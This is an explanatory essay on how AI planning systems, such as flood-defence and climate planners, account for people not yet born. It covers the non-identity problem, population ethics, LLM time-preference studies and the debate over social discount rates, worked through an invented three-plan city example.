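# How an AI planner should represent people who do not yet exist

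## Why are people who do not yet exist hard to plan for?

Future people will live only after someone has chosen a plan, and that choice may affect which people exist and how many. Philosophers have asked for more than a century what the living owe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* traces the modern discussion from Henry Sidgwick, who considered the moral status of future beings, through Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on how much a society should save, to John Rawls, who gave the first systematic account of obligations to future people within a theory of justice. Derek Parfit then defined most of the problems that philosophers in the field still work on.

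The question is now also an engineering one. An AI planner is an AI system that searches for, compares or recommends courses of action over a long period, whether or not humans make the final decision. Researchers have begun to build AI planners for flood defences, with plans that run to the end of this century. Most of the people who will live behind those defences in 2100 have not yet been born.

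### What a planner consists of

In *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Adaptation*, Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (2026) describe a planner for the inner city of Copenhagen, where a cloudburst in 2011 did about 6 billion kroner of damage. The planner has the parts any such system needs.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For Copenhagen it lists the road damage, travel delays, abandoned trips and remaining effect of earlier drainage works in each of 29 zones a few blocks wide. The *actions* are the options the system can choose from. Each year, in each zone, it can do nothing or take one of seven measures, such as building storage tanks, laying porous asphalt or installing planters that soak up rain. A *model* predicts what follows from an action in a given state. This one draws a single rainstorm per year from Danish climate projections, simulates the water's flow over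 a digital map of the terrain, and reroutes 84,000 trips around the flooded streets. The *objective* turns each outcome into a score. Here the score is the negative of the year's total cost in kroner, covering repairs, lost time, abandoned trips, construction and upkeep. The *horizon* is the date after which outcomes no longer count, which Costa and colleagues set at 2100.

Put together, these parts define a search. If r₁ is the score in the first year, r₂ the score in the second and so on, the system looks for the policy (a rule that picks actions for every state) with the highest expected value of

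r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

up to the horizon. The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1; anything below 1 makes later years count for less. Eight options in 29 zones over 77 years allow roughly 4 × 10²⁰¹⁶ different plans, so nobody can check them one by one. The system instead uses reinforcement learning, which means trial and error over millions of simulated steps. Under a middling climate scenario its policy scored 22% better than doing nothing.

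In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He objects that people can seldom write down an objective completely and correctly. Over a long horizon, the omissions have more time to matter. The Copenhagen planning tool bases the trips of simulated residents in 2095 on a present-day travel survey, and it prices pedestrians' lost time in that year using the transport ministry's 2022 tables. In *Learning long term climate-resilient transport adaptation pathways*, a companion paper made with the municipality, Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (2026) warn that an objective measured in money may omit who gains and who loses. They present the tool as a way to explore plans and advise against treating its output as the single best plan.

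### People who cannot speak, and people who do not exist

Many living people cannot tell a planner what they want, and medicine has long experience in deciding for them. When an adult patient loses the capacity to choose, a relative or other surrogate usually decides by *substituted judgment*, which means trying to make the decision the patient would have made (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*). *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question (what would this patient have decided?) and a moral claim (the right choice is the one that matches the answer). Surrogates often get the factual question wrong, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. But the question has an answer, because the patient held values when last autonomous and may have talked about them or written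 them down.

A surrogate for an infant has no past choices to go on, but can use the *best interests* standard and ask what would generally be good for the patient. There is still a particular infant, who cries when something hurts and who in twenty years can complain about what the adults did. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone an AI system will affect, and suggest in a footnote that small children and animals may need "dedicated others" to represent them. AI systems will affect future people too, but the footnote doesn't list them. Someone representing future people could not check a guess against past choices, present distress or later complaints before the city acted on it.

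Some philosophers think future people do not have rights. Richard De George argued in 1981 that future generations cannot now be the bearers of anything because they do not yet exist. Defenders of the Will Theory of rights reach a similar conclusion because they think only someone able to exercise a right can hold it, and people of the distant future cannot exercise rights against the living. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that future people need not hold rights now. They will have interests when they live, and acts today can set those interests back. A person who plants a booby-trap can maim someone born thirty years later, and it would be odd to excuse the act because of the victim's date of birth. The reply seems sound, but although it shows that future people count, it does not show how to plan for them.

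### Four difficulties

A dam built today holds back a river's silt, and a century later farmers on the delta may be working poorer soil because of it. Those farmers cannot answer the planner's survey, vote out the minister or refuse to buy the electricity. By the time they can object, the engineers will be dead and the valley will have been under water for three generations. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that future people, unlike most groups, cannot press their own interests through politics or markets. They also cannot retaliate, because earlier generations have power over distant later ones but not the reverse.

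The absence of feedback is a problem for any planner, and especially for AI, because developers rely on feedback so heavily. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes current methods of fitting AI systems to human values as reliant on short-term signals, such as ratings of conversations and comparisons between pairs of answers. Russell's alternative to the standard model also depends on feedback. He wants machines to start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour, which he calls the "ultimate source of information". The delta farmers of 2126 do not exist yet, so they provide no behaviour to learn from. Forecasts can fill part of the gap, since those farmers will presumably need clean water and fertile ground. Some predictions are even more likely to hold for the distant future than for the near future. For example, a given resource is more likely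 to have run out in a century than by next year.

People who do not yet exist are hard to plan for when setting a climate target because the plan affects which people will exist. Each person grows from one egg and one sperm, and a delay of seconds before conception would very probably have produced somebody else. A serious target changes where people work, how they travel and what they can afford, which in turn changes who meets whom and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* concludes that any significant climate action taken today will change the timing and manner of conception very widely and for a very long time. Far more modest policies also have this effect. The European Commission found that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than one million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist if their parents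 had all stayed at home.

After enough decades, a planner is comparing two populations with hardly anyone in common. It makes no sense to ask whether a woman who exists only under one plan would have been better off under the other, because she would never have been born. A plan cannot make people worse off if they would never have existed without it, and philosophers call the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. The problem does not arise for a booby-trap that injures someone who would have lived anyway. Parfit uses the term *same people choices* for decisions that do not affect the existence, identity or number of future people. A plan that reshapes a whole city for a century is very unlikely to be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* observes that many writers on duties to the future concentrate on same people choices.

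A new town affects *how many* people there will be. Suppose a planner can fill a site with either family houses around a primary school or studio flats around a railway station. The houses will probably lead to more children. If the options were instead two street layouts with the same mix of homes, the later populations might be the same size but made up of different individuals. Parfit called this second kind of decision a *same-number choice*. *Possible People* quotes his definition, which is that different people exist in each outcome but the number of people is the same. If the number also differs, the decision is a *different-number choice*.

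In a same-number choice, a planner can at least compare the two populations and judge which has the better lives. In a different-number choice, some people in the larger population have no counterpart in the smaller one, so the planner's objective must also put a value on whether they exist. An objective that adds up residents' welfare gives the planner a reason to make room for more residents, while one that averages it gives a reason to keep out anyone who would lower the average. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) offers an early proposal to count only the humans alive when the system chooses, which removes the motive to create new people who are easier to satisfy but also excludes the unborn.

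The last difficulty is that a plan affects *what future people want*. In the dam example, children who grow up beside the reservoir learn to sail on it, and a survey there in sixty years might well find the dam popular. If the valley had stayed dry, other children would have grown up among its orchards, and few of them would have agreed to flood it. Each plan could therefore win a vote among the people who grew up with it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that dealing with an AI system helps to form people's preferences as well as revealing them, so a measure of satisfaction alone cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they come to want.

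Better forecasting would help with the missing feedback but much less with the other problems. Even if a planner had a truthful survey from the year 2126 for every plan, the surveys would come from different people, in different numbers, with wants that each plan had helped to form. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the surveys against each other.

### Defend, Relocate or Patch

An invented example shows these problems without the engineering. A coastal city of 1 million people faces a rising sea. To keep the arithmetic short, only one generation follows, 100 years later. The city has three options. *Defend* builds a permanent sea wall and keeps the city at its present size. *Relocate* moves the city to higher ground, which causes some hardship for the people who have to move but leaves the city room to grow. *Patch* repairs the damage after each flood and spends the savings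 on present residents, while the city slowly empties.

The numbers below are made up. They are welfare levels, which measure how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A level of zero means the life is neither good nor bad for that person.

| Plan | Welfare of the 1 million people alive now | Number of people in 100 years | Their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | 6 | 1 million | 6 |
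| Relocate | 5 | 2 million | 4 |
| Patch | 7 | 0.5 million | 5 |

The people alive now are the same in every row, so the plans can be compared for them in the ordinary way. Patch is best for them and Relocate is worst. We assume that nobody in the later generation would exist under more than one plan, so none of them could have had a better life under another plan. Their lives are all above zero. Defend leads to the best later lives and Relocate to the most of them. Each plan results in a different total number of people who ever live, so the city faces a different-number choice between any two plans.

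Researchers have already given an AI system similar options. *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (2025), by Kairui Feng, Ning Lin and colleagues at Princeton and Rutgers, simulated the defence of Manhattan under roughly 80,000 scenarios of sea-level rise, with a new decision every ten years until 2100. The system could protect land with a sea wall, accommodate the water by flood-proofing homes, or retreat by encouraging or compelling residents to leave. A mixture of the three cost 5–15% less than a sea wall alone, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses*. The score was the cost of the defences plus the expected flood damage, so a $30 million wall with $15 million of damage beats a $10 million wall with $50 million of damage. Such a score would rank Defend, Relocate and Patch by total cost. It would leave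 out every figure in the table, including the difference between half a million later lives and 2 million.

There are three main proposals for representing people who do not yet exist. The first is to use proxy preferences, which a planner takes or constructs from somebody who does exist and uses in place of a future person's own. The second is to rule out certain plans, however popular they are today, using principles of population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. The third is to give a human office, such as a commissioner or an ombudsman, the task of speaking for future people while the city can still change its plan.

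## How do current AI methods treat future people by default?

Engineers who build an AI planner choose whose opinions to collect, how to combine them and what the system should measure. These choices determine how the planner treats people who do not yet exist, though engineers seldom decide explicitly how it should treat them.

### A society whose members never change

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) ask when a society could safely hand decisions such as tax rates and public spending to an AI system. To answer this, they use a *social Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of step-by-step planning, with states, actions and rewards like those of the Copenhagen planner. In the social version, the reward depends on how satisfied each member of a society would be.

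Suppose the society has N members, and u₁(s) is the satisfaction of member 1 in state s, u₂(s) that of member 2, and so on. The planner combines these numbers into

W(s) = [(u₁(s)^q + u₂(s)^q + … + u_N(s)^q) / N]^(1/q)

This is a power mean, in which a lower q gives more weight to worse-off members. If two members have satisfaction 2 and 8, q = 1 gives the ordinary average of 5, while q = −1 gives 3.2. As q falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches 2, the satisfaction of the worse-off member.

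The reward for an action is the expected value of W in the next state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer multiply rewards by a discount factor below 1 for each step of delay, reasoning that humans prefer immediate reward, and add them up with no end date. They define an AI system as aligned if and only if it always acts to maximize the expected sum.

No government can ask everybody about everything, so the planner works from a sample. A predictive model generates possible next states, and a group of assessors, all existing members of the society, report how satisfied they would be in each. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a near-optimal policy exists if the predictive model's error is below a limit proportional to (1 − γ)⁶, where γ is the discount factor. For a given tolerance, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this limit a million times smaller, so the guarantee is hardest to get for planners that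 give the distant future the most weight.

The proof also assumes that a society's membership and everyone's utilities stay constant, so nobody is born, dies or changes their preferences. Berdoz and Wattenhofer state this assumption explicitly and observe that serving a society's future interests is ill-defined if those interests change. The assumption may be tolerable for setting next year's tax rates, but it leaves out most of the problem of planning a sea wall.

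The choice between Defend, Relocate and Patch shows what goes wrong when people are born. If the members remain the 1 million people alive now, the planner scores the city in 100 years by how much those people like the idea of it. The formula leaves out the 2 million later residents under Relocate. A designer could fix this by updating the membership each generation, but then N changes, and dividing by N can change how the plans rank. If the population is constant, the average and the total always rank plans the same way, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them.

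In the example, everyone in a generation has the same welfare, so the power mean equals that welfare for any q. Without discounting, Defend scores 6 + 6 = 12, Patch 7 + 5 = 12 and Relocate 5 + 4 = 9. Any discounting breaks the tie in favour of Patch, under which the city slowly empties. If the planner adds up welfare instead of averaging it, Relocate scores highest with 13 million, against 12 million for Defend and 9.5 million for Patch. Dividing by the number of people made no difference in the original model, but here it determines whether the planner chooses a policy that makes the city grow or shrink.

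Changes in people's preferences are easier to accommodate than changes in who those people are. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) cites work by Micah Carroll and colleagues that formally models changing preferences. The paper itself proposes *temporal pluralism*, in which a system serves different stakeholders' values at different times because it cannot satisfy everyone at once. Its example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, the scheme counts how often each friend has eaten the kind of food they like and multiplies the counts, so a plan scores badly if it neglects anyone for long.

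Klassen and colleagues mention that an AI system might influence demographic change, and that economists have studied how to combine the utilities of different generations. But their formal scheme returns a list of exactly n numbers at each checkpoint, one for each of n stakeholders, so an unborn resident's entry would have to be either zero or blank. A zero makes the product of the entries zero for every plan the city could pick. If the entry is blank, the product gains a factor once the resident arrives, and the effect depends on the units, since an extra resident raises the product if the scores are above 1 and lowers it if they are fractions. Extending the scheme to a growing city would require first deciding what an additional person is worth.

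### Learning from people who are already here

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted scores. All the judgements come from people who already exist.

In a footnote to *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) raised a worry about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a related method in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Eckersley suggested that such methods may already commit their users to more person-affecting views "by pooling the preferences of existing agents". On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and the view's narrow form counts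 only people who will exist whatever is chosen. Eckersley added that the result could be a "dictatorship of the present", a term economists use for a rule that lets nothing after some date affect the ranking of plans.

The worry may also apply to human feedback, although raters can answer with other people's interests in mind. A rater could prefer Defend for the sake of those who will live behind the wall in a century, and a model trained on that rater's judgements would tend to favour it too. Pooling present judgements therefore does not strictly imply a person-affecting view, but it does make future people count only as much as the raters care about them. If the raters lose interest in future people, no other answers offset that.

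The default treatment of future people can matter even when nobody thinks of the system as a long-range planner. Eckersley gives the example of software that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. It has to trade off patients' life spans, quality of life and fertility, so it affects who is born whether or not its designers put a value on births. He also doubts that human supervisors will reliably catch such problems, because people often miss important ethical principles and can make a chain of decisions with consequences they did not intend.

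LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI system can be well aligned for one principal, meaning a person whose preferences or interests it is meant to serve, and badly aligned for another. LaCroix separates those who build, sell, regulate or use a system from the stakeholders it affects directly or indirectly. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that the software affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. A child born behind the sea wall in 2090 would also count as a stakeholder by this definition. But LaCroix looks to institutions through which affected communities can contest and reshape decisions, and the child will be unable to contest decisions made in 2026.

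*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* objects to the assumption that users' immediate preferences reliably indicate what will benefit them and society over time. It cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. Ratings collected after each session could easily have missed this loss. Following the specialists for longer would help, because they can still be tested. A planner cannot use this remedy for people born after its plan can no longer be changed.

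### Planners for the climate and for cities

Climate planners look much further ahead than a rater comparing two answers. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) describes JUSTICE, which trains software agents on a combined model of the climate and the economy. The model covers 57 regions, which the researchers group into 12 agents to keep the computing manageable. In each simulated year from 2015 to 2300, every agent chooses what share of its emissions to cut and what share of its income to reinvest. The remaining emissions warm the planet, and the warming damages the economy.

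The reward has two parts. One is 1 divided by the rise in global temperature, so less warming scores higher. The other is the world's total economic output after climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. All 12 agents receive the same reward. The researchers sampled 100 weightings of the two parts rather than fixing one, trained a set of agents for each, and kept the 22 policies that no other policy beat on both. They offer these policies as a range of options for negotiators, not as recommendations.

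The agents learn to maximise the discounted sum of rewards over a planning horizon that includes later generations, so a hotter planet or a poorer economy in 2250 lowers a policy's score. In two of the policies, earlier people give up output for the benefit of later people. Under a compromise policy, world output is slightly lower in the near term than under RICE50+, an older model that optimises a single objective, but eventually exceeds it by hundreds of trillions of dollars. A stricter climate policy starts with the lowest output of all and catches up with RICE50+ as growth picks up after 2150.

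JUSTICE's equity index does not capture that transfer, because it only compares the 12 regions' emissions within a given year. It is a Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximal inequality. Under RICE50+ it rises to around 0.5 by 2100, and the compromise policy has the lowest average. But a policy could score 0 in every year while everyone alive in 2250 was far worse off than everyone alive in 2050. Biswas and colleagues say fair policy design will need separate equity objectives and propose building them from regional damage and regional costs, which would improve the comparison between regions but still not compare generations.

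JUSTICE also takes its population figures from outside projections. The compromise policy leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2300, yet within a given projection, the population is the same as under a policy that keeps the planet cooler. The system therefore avoids different-number choices by assuming that no policy affects how many people exist.

An earlier paper, *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), left people out of its model. The model is simpler, and its state consists of excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. The main reward grows with the distance from *planetary boundaries*, which are limits that would bring disastrous and irreversible consequences if crossed. The successful agents acted early, mostly by making renewables cheaper and slowing economic growth at the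 same time. They still did so when the researchers cut the reward to a quarter for every step on which an agent used both measures. Such a policy benefits future people without requiring anyone to estimate how many there will be or what they will want. But a crowded planet and an almost empty one get the same score if their carbon, output and knowledge match.

City planners have begun to use language models, including to help draft policy and evaluate zoning, according to *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025). Some of these systems simulate residents. *LiPUP-MA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate a day in the lives of 300 residents under a draft plan for a neighbourhood about 2 kilometres across. The simulated residents travel around and comment on the places they visit. A second language model uses the comments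 to revise the plan, and the process repeats. In a district of Beijing, simulated workers commented that an industrial area was easy to reach but had too little shade and too few places to take a break, so the second model changed three industrial plots in the plan into a park, a recreation area and offices.

After three cycles, the average trip had fallen from 448 to 364 metres in Beijing and from 652 to 564 metres in a Berlin neighbourhood. Satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 2.57 to 2.69 in Beijing and from 2.57 to 3.12 in Berlin. The language model that simulated the residents also produced these scores. Three project researchers scored a sample of 50 simulated residents themselves, and the model's scores agreed with theirs 86% of the time. This is evidence that the model can judge a simulated day as a person would, but it does not show that real residents would enjoy living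 there.

Ni and colleagues generate profiles of simulated residents from aggregate census statistics, which for Beijing date from 2020. A park or a school may well last 50 years, but the planner tests it on people with the ages, jobs and households of the last census. The planner also cannot alter residential land, so its revisions never change the number of homes. Ni and colleagues leave planning for an evolving population to future work. A programmer could easily write a profile for a resident born in 2090, but it is unclear whether a language model can represent such a person.

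### Dollars now or dollars later

A city might ask a general-purpose language model which plan is best. The model's answer would depend partly on how it weighs the present against the future. Researchers have tried to measure this with a method from psychology. They have the model choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, and vary the amounts until its choice changes.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and larger sums after various delays. GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which value drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Human choices tend to follow the same pattern, and larger models fit it better than small ones. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-question test and found that language models discounted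 three to eight times less steeply than people. $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today at the human rate the paper cites, and at least $67 at its upper limit for the models' rate.

Other tests found much less consistent choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) had 12 models choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a slightly smaller sum sooner, and instructed them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their choices by nearly as much as the test allowed. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future, and a few models gave the same answer every time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between smaller sums today and about $25, $55 or $85 later. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not reliably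 become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew. The curves in *Utility Engineering* may be neater partly because its main analysis excluded models with inconsistent answers.

Some of the disorder comes from a lack of competence, which newer models have largely overcome. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 investment questions, each a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. In some questions the investor had a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. One small model, Qwen3-4B, still picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose correctly in 95–100% of cases, although the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

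Researchers can also change how strongly a model favours long-term outcomes by altering its internal activity while it is running. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B and raised the odds of it favouring a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports tests of a similar intervention on 768 questions about taking money now or later. If an operator can adjust this preference, there is no special reason to think that the level set by training is right for a city.

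Even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, they would reveal little about its attitude to people born a century from now. One reason is that choices over weeks or months cannot show whether the model would follow a hyperbolic curve, an exponential curve or neither over a century. If the hyperbolic curve that values $100 in 100 days at $67 continued for 100 years, a benefit would keep about 0.5% of its value. An exponential curve, which shrinks value by the same proportion every day, can match it exactly at 100 days, but after 100 years it would leave less than one part in 10^60.

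The larger reason is that both payments go to the same person. Someone who takes $20 today instead of $25 next month may need the cash, plan to invest it, or doubt that the $25 will arrive. None of this bears on what they would give up for a stranger, so how they handle their own money doesn't settle whether they would vote for Patch or Defend. Under Defend, each of the 1 million people alive now gives up one point of welfare compared with Patch, and the benefits go to a different million people who would not exist under Patch.

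A public policy test comes closer to considering future people. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had language models vote on policy statements, such as whether to keep tariffs low. In some versions the model acted as a delegate, voting as the people it represented would want, and in others as a trustee, voting for their long-term interests. One trustee version asked the model to give a score for each five-year period after the vote. The last period ended after 30 years, before many of the people who will depend on a new sea wall are born.

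## Should a benefit count for less because it comes later?

A planner that looks more than 30 years ahead needs a rule for weighing distant benefits against near ones. Economists call the yearly rate at which a government marks down later benefits the *social discount rate*. Small differences in this rate matter a great deal over a century. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at a rate of 1%, but only about $20,000 at 4%.

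### Reasons to discount

One reason to discount a later benefit is that later people may be richer. An extra $1,000 makes more difference to a family living on $10,000 a year than to one living on $100,000. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, people in a century will be about 4.5 times as rich as people today, so the same sum will do less for them.

Later people also may never exist. If the chance of a catastrophe that ends human life is 0.1% each year, there is about a 90% chance that somebody will be alive in 100 years to enjoy the benefit. A planner can multiply the benefit by that probability without treating anyone's welfare as less important.

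A city can also invest its money. One dollar that earns 2% a year above inflation grows to about $7.20 in a century. A sea wall that returns $5 per dollar over that time leaves later residents with less than a fund would, provided the city actually sets up the fund and nobody spends it before then.

*Pure time preference* means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. It applies even to people who are certain to exist and will be no richer than people today.

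The arguments from growth and investment concern money, so they give no reason to discount the welfare figures for Defend, Relocate and Patch. A welfare level already takes account of how rich someone is, and welfare cannot be invested to earn a return. The UK Treasury has applied similar reasoning to health. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) examined the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, which then discounted most benefits at 3.5% a year but health at 1.5%, on the grounds that future growth in incomes was not relevant to health. Freeman and Groom would rather convert health into money, increase its monetary value by about 2% a year and apply the ordinary rate, which gives almost the same answer.

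The chance that people will not exist matters to welfare, but it belongs in the planner's model of the world, not in the discount rate. Freeman and Groom note that the old Treasury rate included 1% for a mixture of existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence, in unspecified proportions. An AI planner has a further reason to keep such risks separate, because its plan may change them. A sea wall affects the chance that anyone will live in the city in 2126, and a discount factor chosen in advance does not reflect that.

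### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually combine growth and pure time preference in a formula named after Frank Ramsey. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, present the standard version, which needs three quantities:

- δ is the yearly rate of pure time preference.
- g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person.
- η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η = 1, doubling someone's income halves the welfare they get from an extra pound. If η = 1.25, it divides that welfare by about 2.4.

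Suppose consumption per person is C₀ today and C₀e^(gt) after t years. An extra pound adds welfare in proportion to consumption raised to the power −η, and the planner multiplies welfare in year t by e^(−δt). A pound in year t is therefore worth this fraction of a pound today:

e^(−δt) × (C₀e^(gt))^(−η) / C₀^(−η) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

The value falls at a constant yearly rate, which gives the Ramsey formula:

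discount rate = δ + ηg

Freeman and Groom recommend δ = 0.5%, η = 1.25 and g = 1.5% for the UK. The formula then gives a discount rate of 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%, most of which comes from growth. After 100 years, people are about 4.5 times as rich, so an extra pound adds only 15% as much welfare as it would today. Pure time preference multiplies this by 0.61, so a pound received then is worth about 9 pence now.

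But growth may be lower than expected, and an extra pound does the most good in futures where people are poor. Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 percentage points to allow for rare economic disasters, which lowers the rate to 1.875%. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, the basic formula would give a rate of 0.5% − 1.25% = −0.75%, and a pound in 100 years would be worth about twice as much as a pound now.

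The formula also assumes that the project is too small to alter the economy's growth, but moving a city of 1 million people is a large project. Under Patch, average welfare falls from 7 to 5, while under Defend it stays at 6, so no single growth rate could suit both plans. Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard discount rate for "transformational" projects, partly because such projects may themselves affect growth. They recommend analyzing welfare directly instead, which still leaves open the question of pure time preference.

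### The dispute over pure time preference

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from a universal point of view, when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey agreed in 1928, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on weak imagination. Because discounting compounds, a pure discount rate of 1.5% a year makes preventing one death today worth more than preventing 1,700 equally bad deaths 500 years from now.

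Nicholas Stern followed this tradition in his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. He set δ at 0.1%, only to account for the chance that humanity would not survive. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate came to 1.4%, which supported large, early cuts in emissions.

The American economist William Nordhaus objected that governments should base discount rates on how people actually save and invest. If capital earns 4.5% elsewhere, a climate project that earns 1.4% uses money that could have done more for future people. Drupp and colleagues put Nordhaus's own long-term rate at 4.5%, and they quote him criticizing economists who claim to know the right rate.

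Nordhaus's argument is a good guide to which investments a government should choose, but it is weak support for pure time preference. Market returns show at most the sum δ + ηg. If growth is 2%, then δ = 1.5% and η = 1.5 give a rate of 4.5%, but so do δ = 0.1% and η = 2.2. A planner that scores welfare directly uses only δ, so a person living in 100 years gets a weight of 0.22 under the first pair and 0.90 under the second. Market returns also don't show what anyone would give up for a stranger, and neither do language models' choices between payments.

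Other economists worry that a pure rate of zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. Tjalling Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow pointed out that it can require enormous savings, because each sacrifice today may benefit many later generations. In a textbook economy where all income comes from capital that earns a constant return r, the best share of income to save is (r − δ)/(ηr). With δ = 0 and η = 1.25, people should save 80% of their income. With η = 1, the formula gives 100%, so people would never consume anything, which cannot be the best plan.

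These figures look absurd, since the world saves roughly a quarter of its income. Pure time preference does not fix them, because with a return of 4% and η = 1.25, raising δ to 1.5% still implies saving half of all income. Much of the problem comes from the textbook model, which leaves out wages, technical progress and the fall in returns as capital accumulates. Someone who accepts Ramsey's view could also reply that morality allows people to give less than the ideal amount, even though the welfare they fail to provide is worth no less.

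Defenders of *partiality* think people may care more about those close to them. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of philosophers in which one respondent thought it morally acceptable, and in many contexts required, to give more weight to "those nearer and dearer to us". Another said that time in itself has no moral significance. Most people don't think it wrong for parents to favour their own children. But closeness to later people doesn't fall by the same percentage every year. A resident may care much more about her grandchildren than about people in the 23rd century, yet care no less about people in the 24th century than those in the 23rd. Many later residents of the city will be descendants of people who live elsewhere today. Partiality might justify some extra weight for the next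 generation or two, but a constant discount factor is a poor way to represent it.

### What experts recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They analysed 197 responses, 185 of which included numbers. The median recommended social discount rate was 2%, the mean was 2.27%, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 10%. More than three-quarters of respondents found 2% acceptable.

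The respondents agreed less about pure time preference. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and one answer was as high as 8%. About 38% chose a figure from 0% to 0.1%, which is close to the views of Ramsey and Stern. Drupp and colleagues therefore rejected the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's conclusion that there was broad agreement on a rate at or near zero.

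Most of the economists did not follow the Ramsey formula closely either. When Drupp and colleagues applied the formula to each respondent's own values for δ, η and g, the mean result was 3.48%, about 1.2 percentage points above the mean rate the economists recommended. Written comments help explain the gap. Respondents who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than others, and those who mentioned environmental scarcity recommended rates about 1 point lower.

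Nesje and colleagues later put the same questions to philosophers. They identified 46 who had published on the subject and received 29 replies, only 15 of which contained numbers. Many philosophers were reluctant to reduce the issue to a few parameters. Eleven of the respondents recommended a discount rate, with a median of 2.4% and a mean of 2.27%, the same as the economists' mean.

Despite this agreement, the philosophers' median pure time preference (δ) was lower than the economists', at 0.075%, and their median η was higher, at 1.25 compared with 1. A lower δ makes the future count for more, while a higher η makes it count for less if incomes are rising. The two differences largely cancelled out when the researchers used the medians in an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and economy. The philosophers' values implied that a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020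 did $219 of damage, and the economists' values implied $227. Both led to warming of about 1.4°C by 2100. So few philosophers gave numbers that their medians are rough guides at best.

Some philosophers would not apply the growth adjustment to every kind of loss. One respondent would set η at 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. On this view, a person's wealth is a good reason to give her less help, but not a good reason to discount harm done to her, such as the flooding of her house.

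### How a discount factor picks the plan

In the three-plan example, let w be the weight on the welfare of people living in 100 years, with the present generation's weight fixed at 1. The scores below add up welfare, which is only one way to compare populations of different sizes. In millions of people times welfare, they are:

- Defend: 6 + 6w
- Relocate: 5 + 8w
- Patch: 7 + 2.5w

Defend beats Patch when 3.5w is greater than 1, and Relocate beats Defend when 2w is greater than 1. So Patch is best when w is below about 0.286, Defend is best when w is between that and 0.5, and Relocate is best when w is above 0.5.

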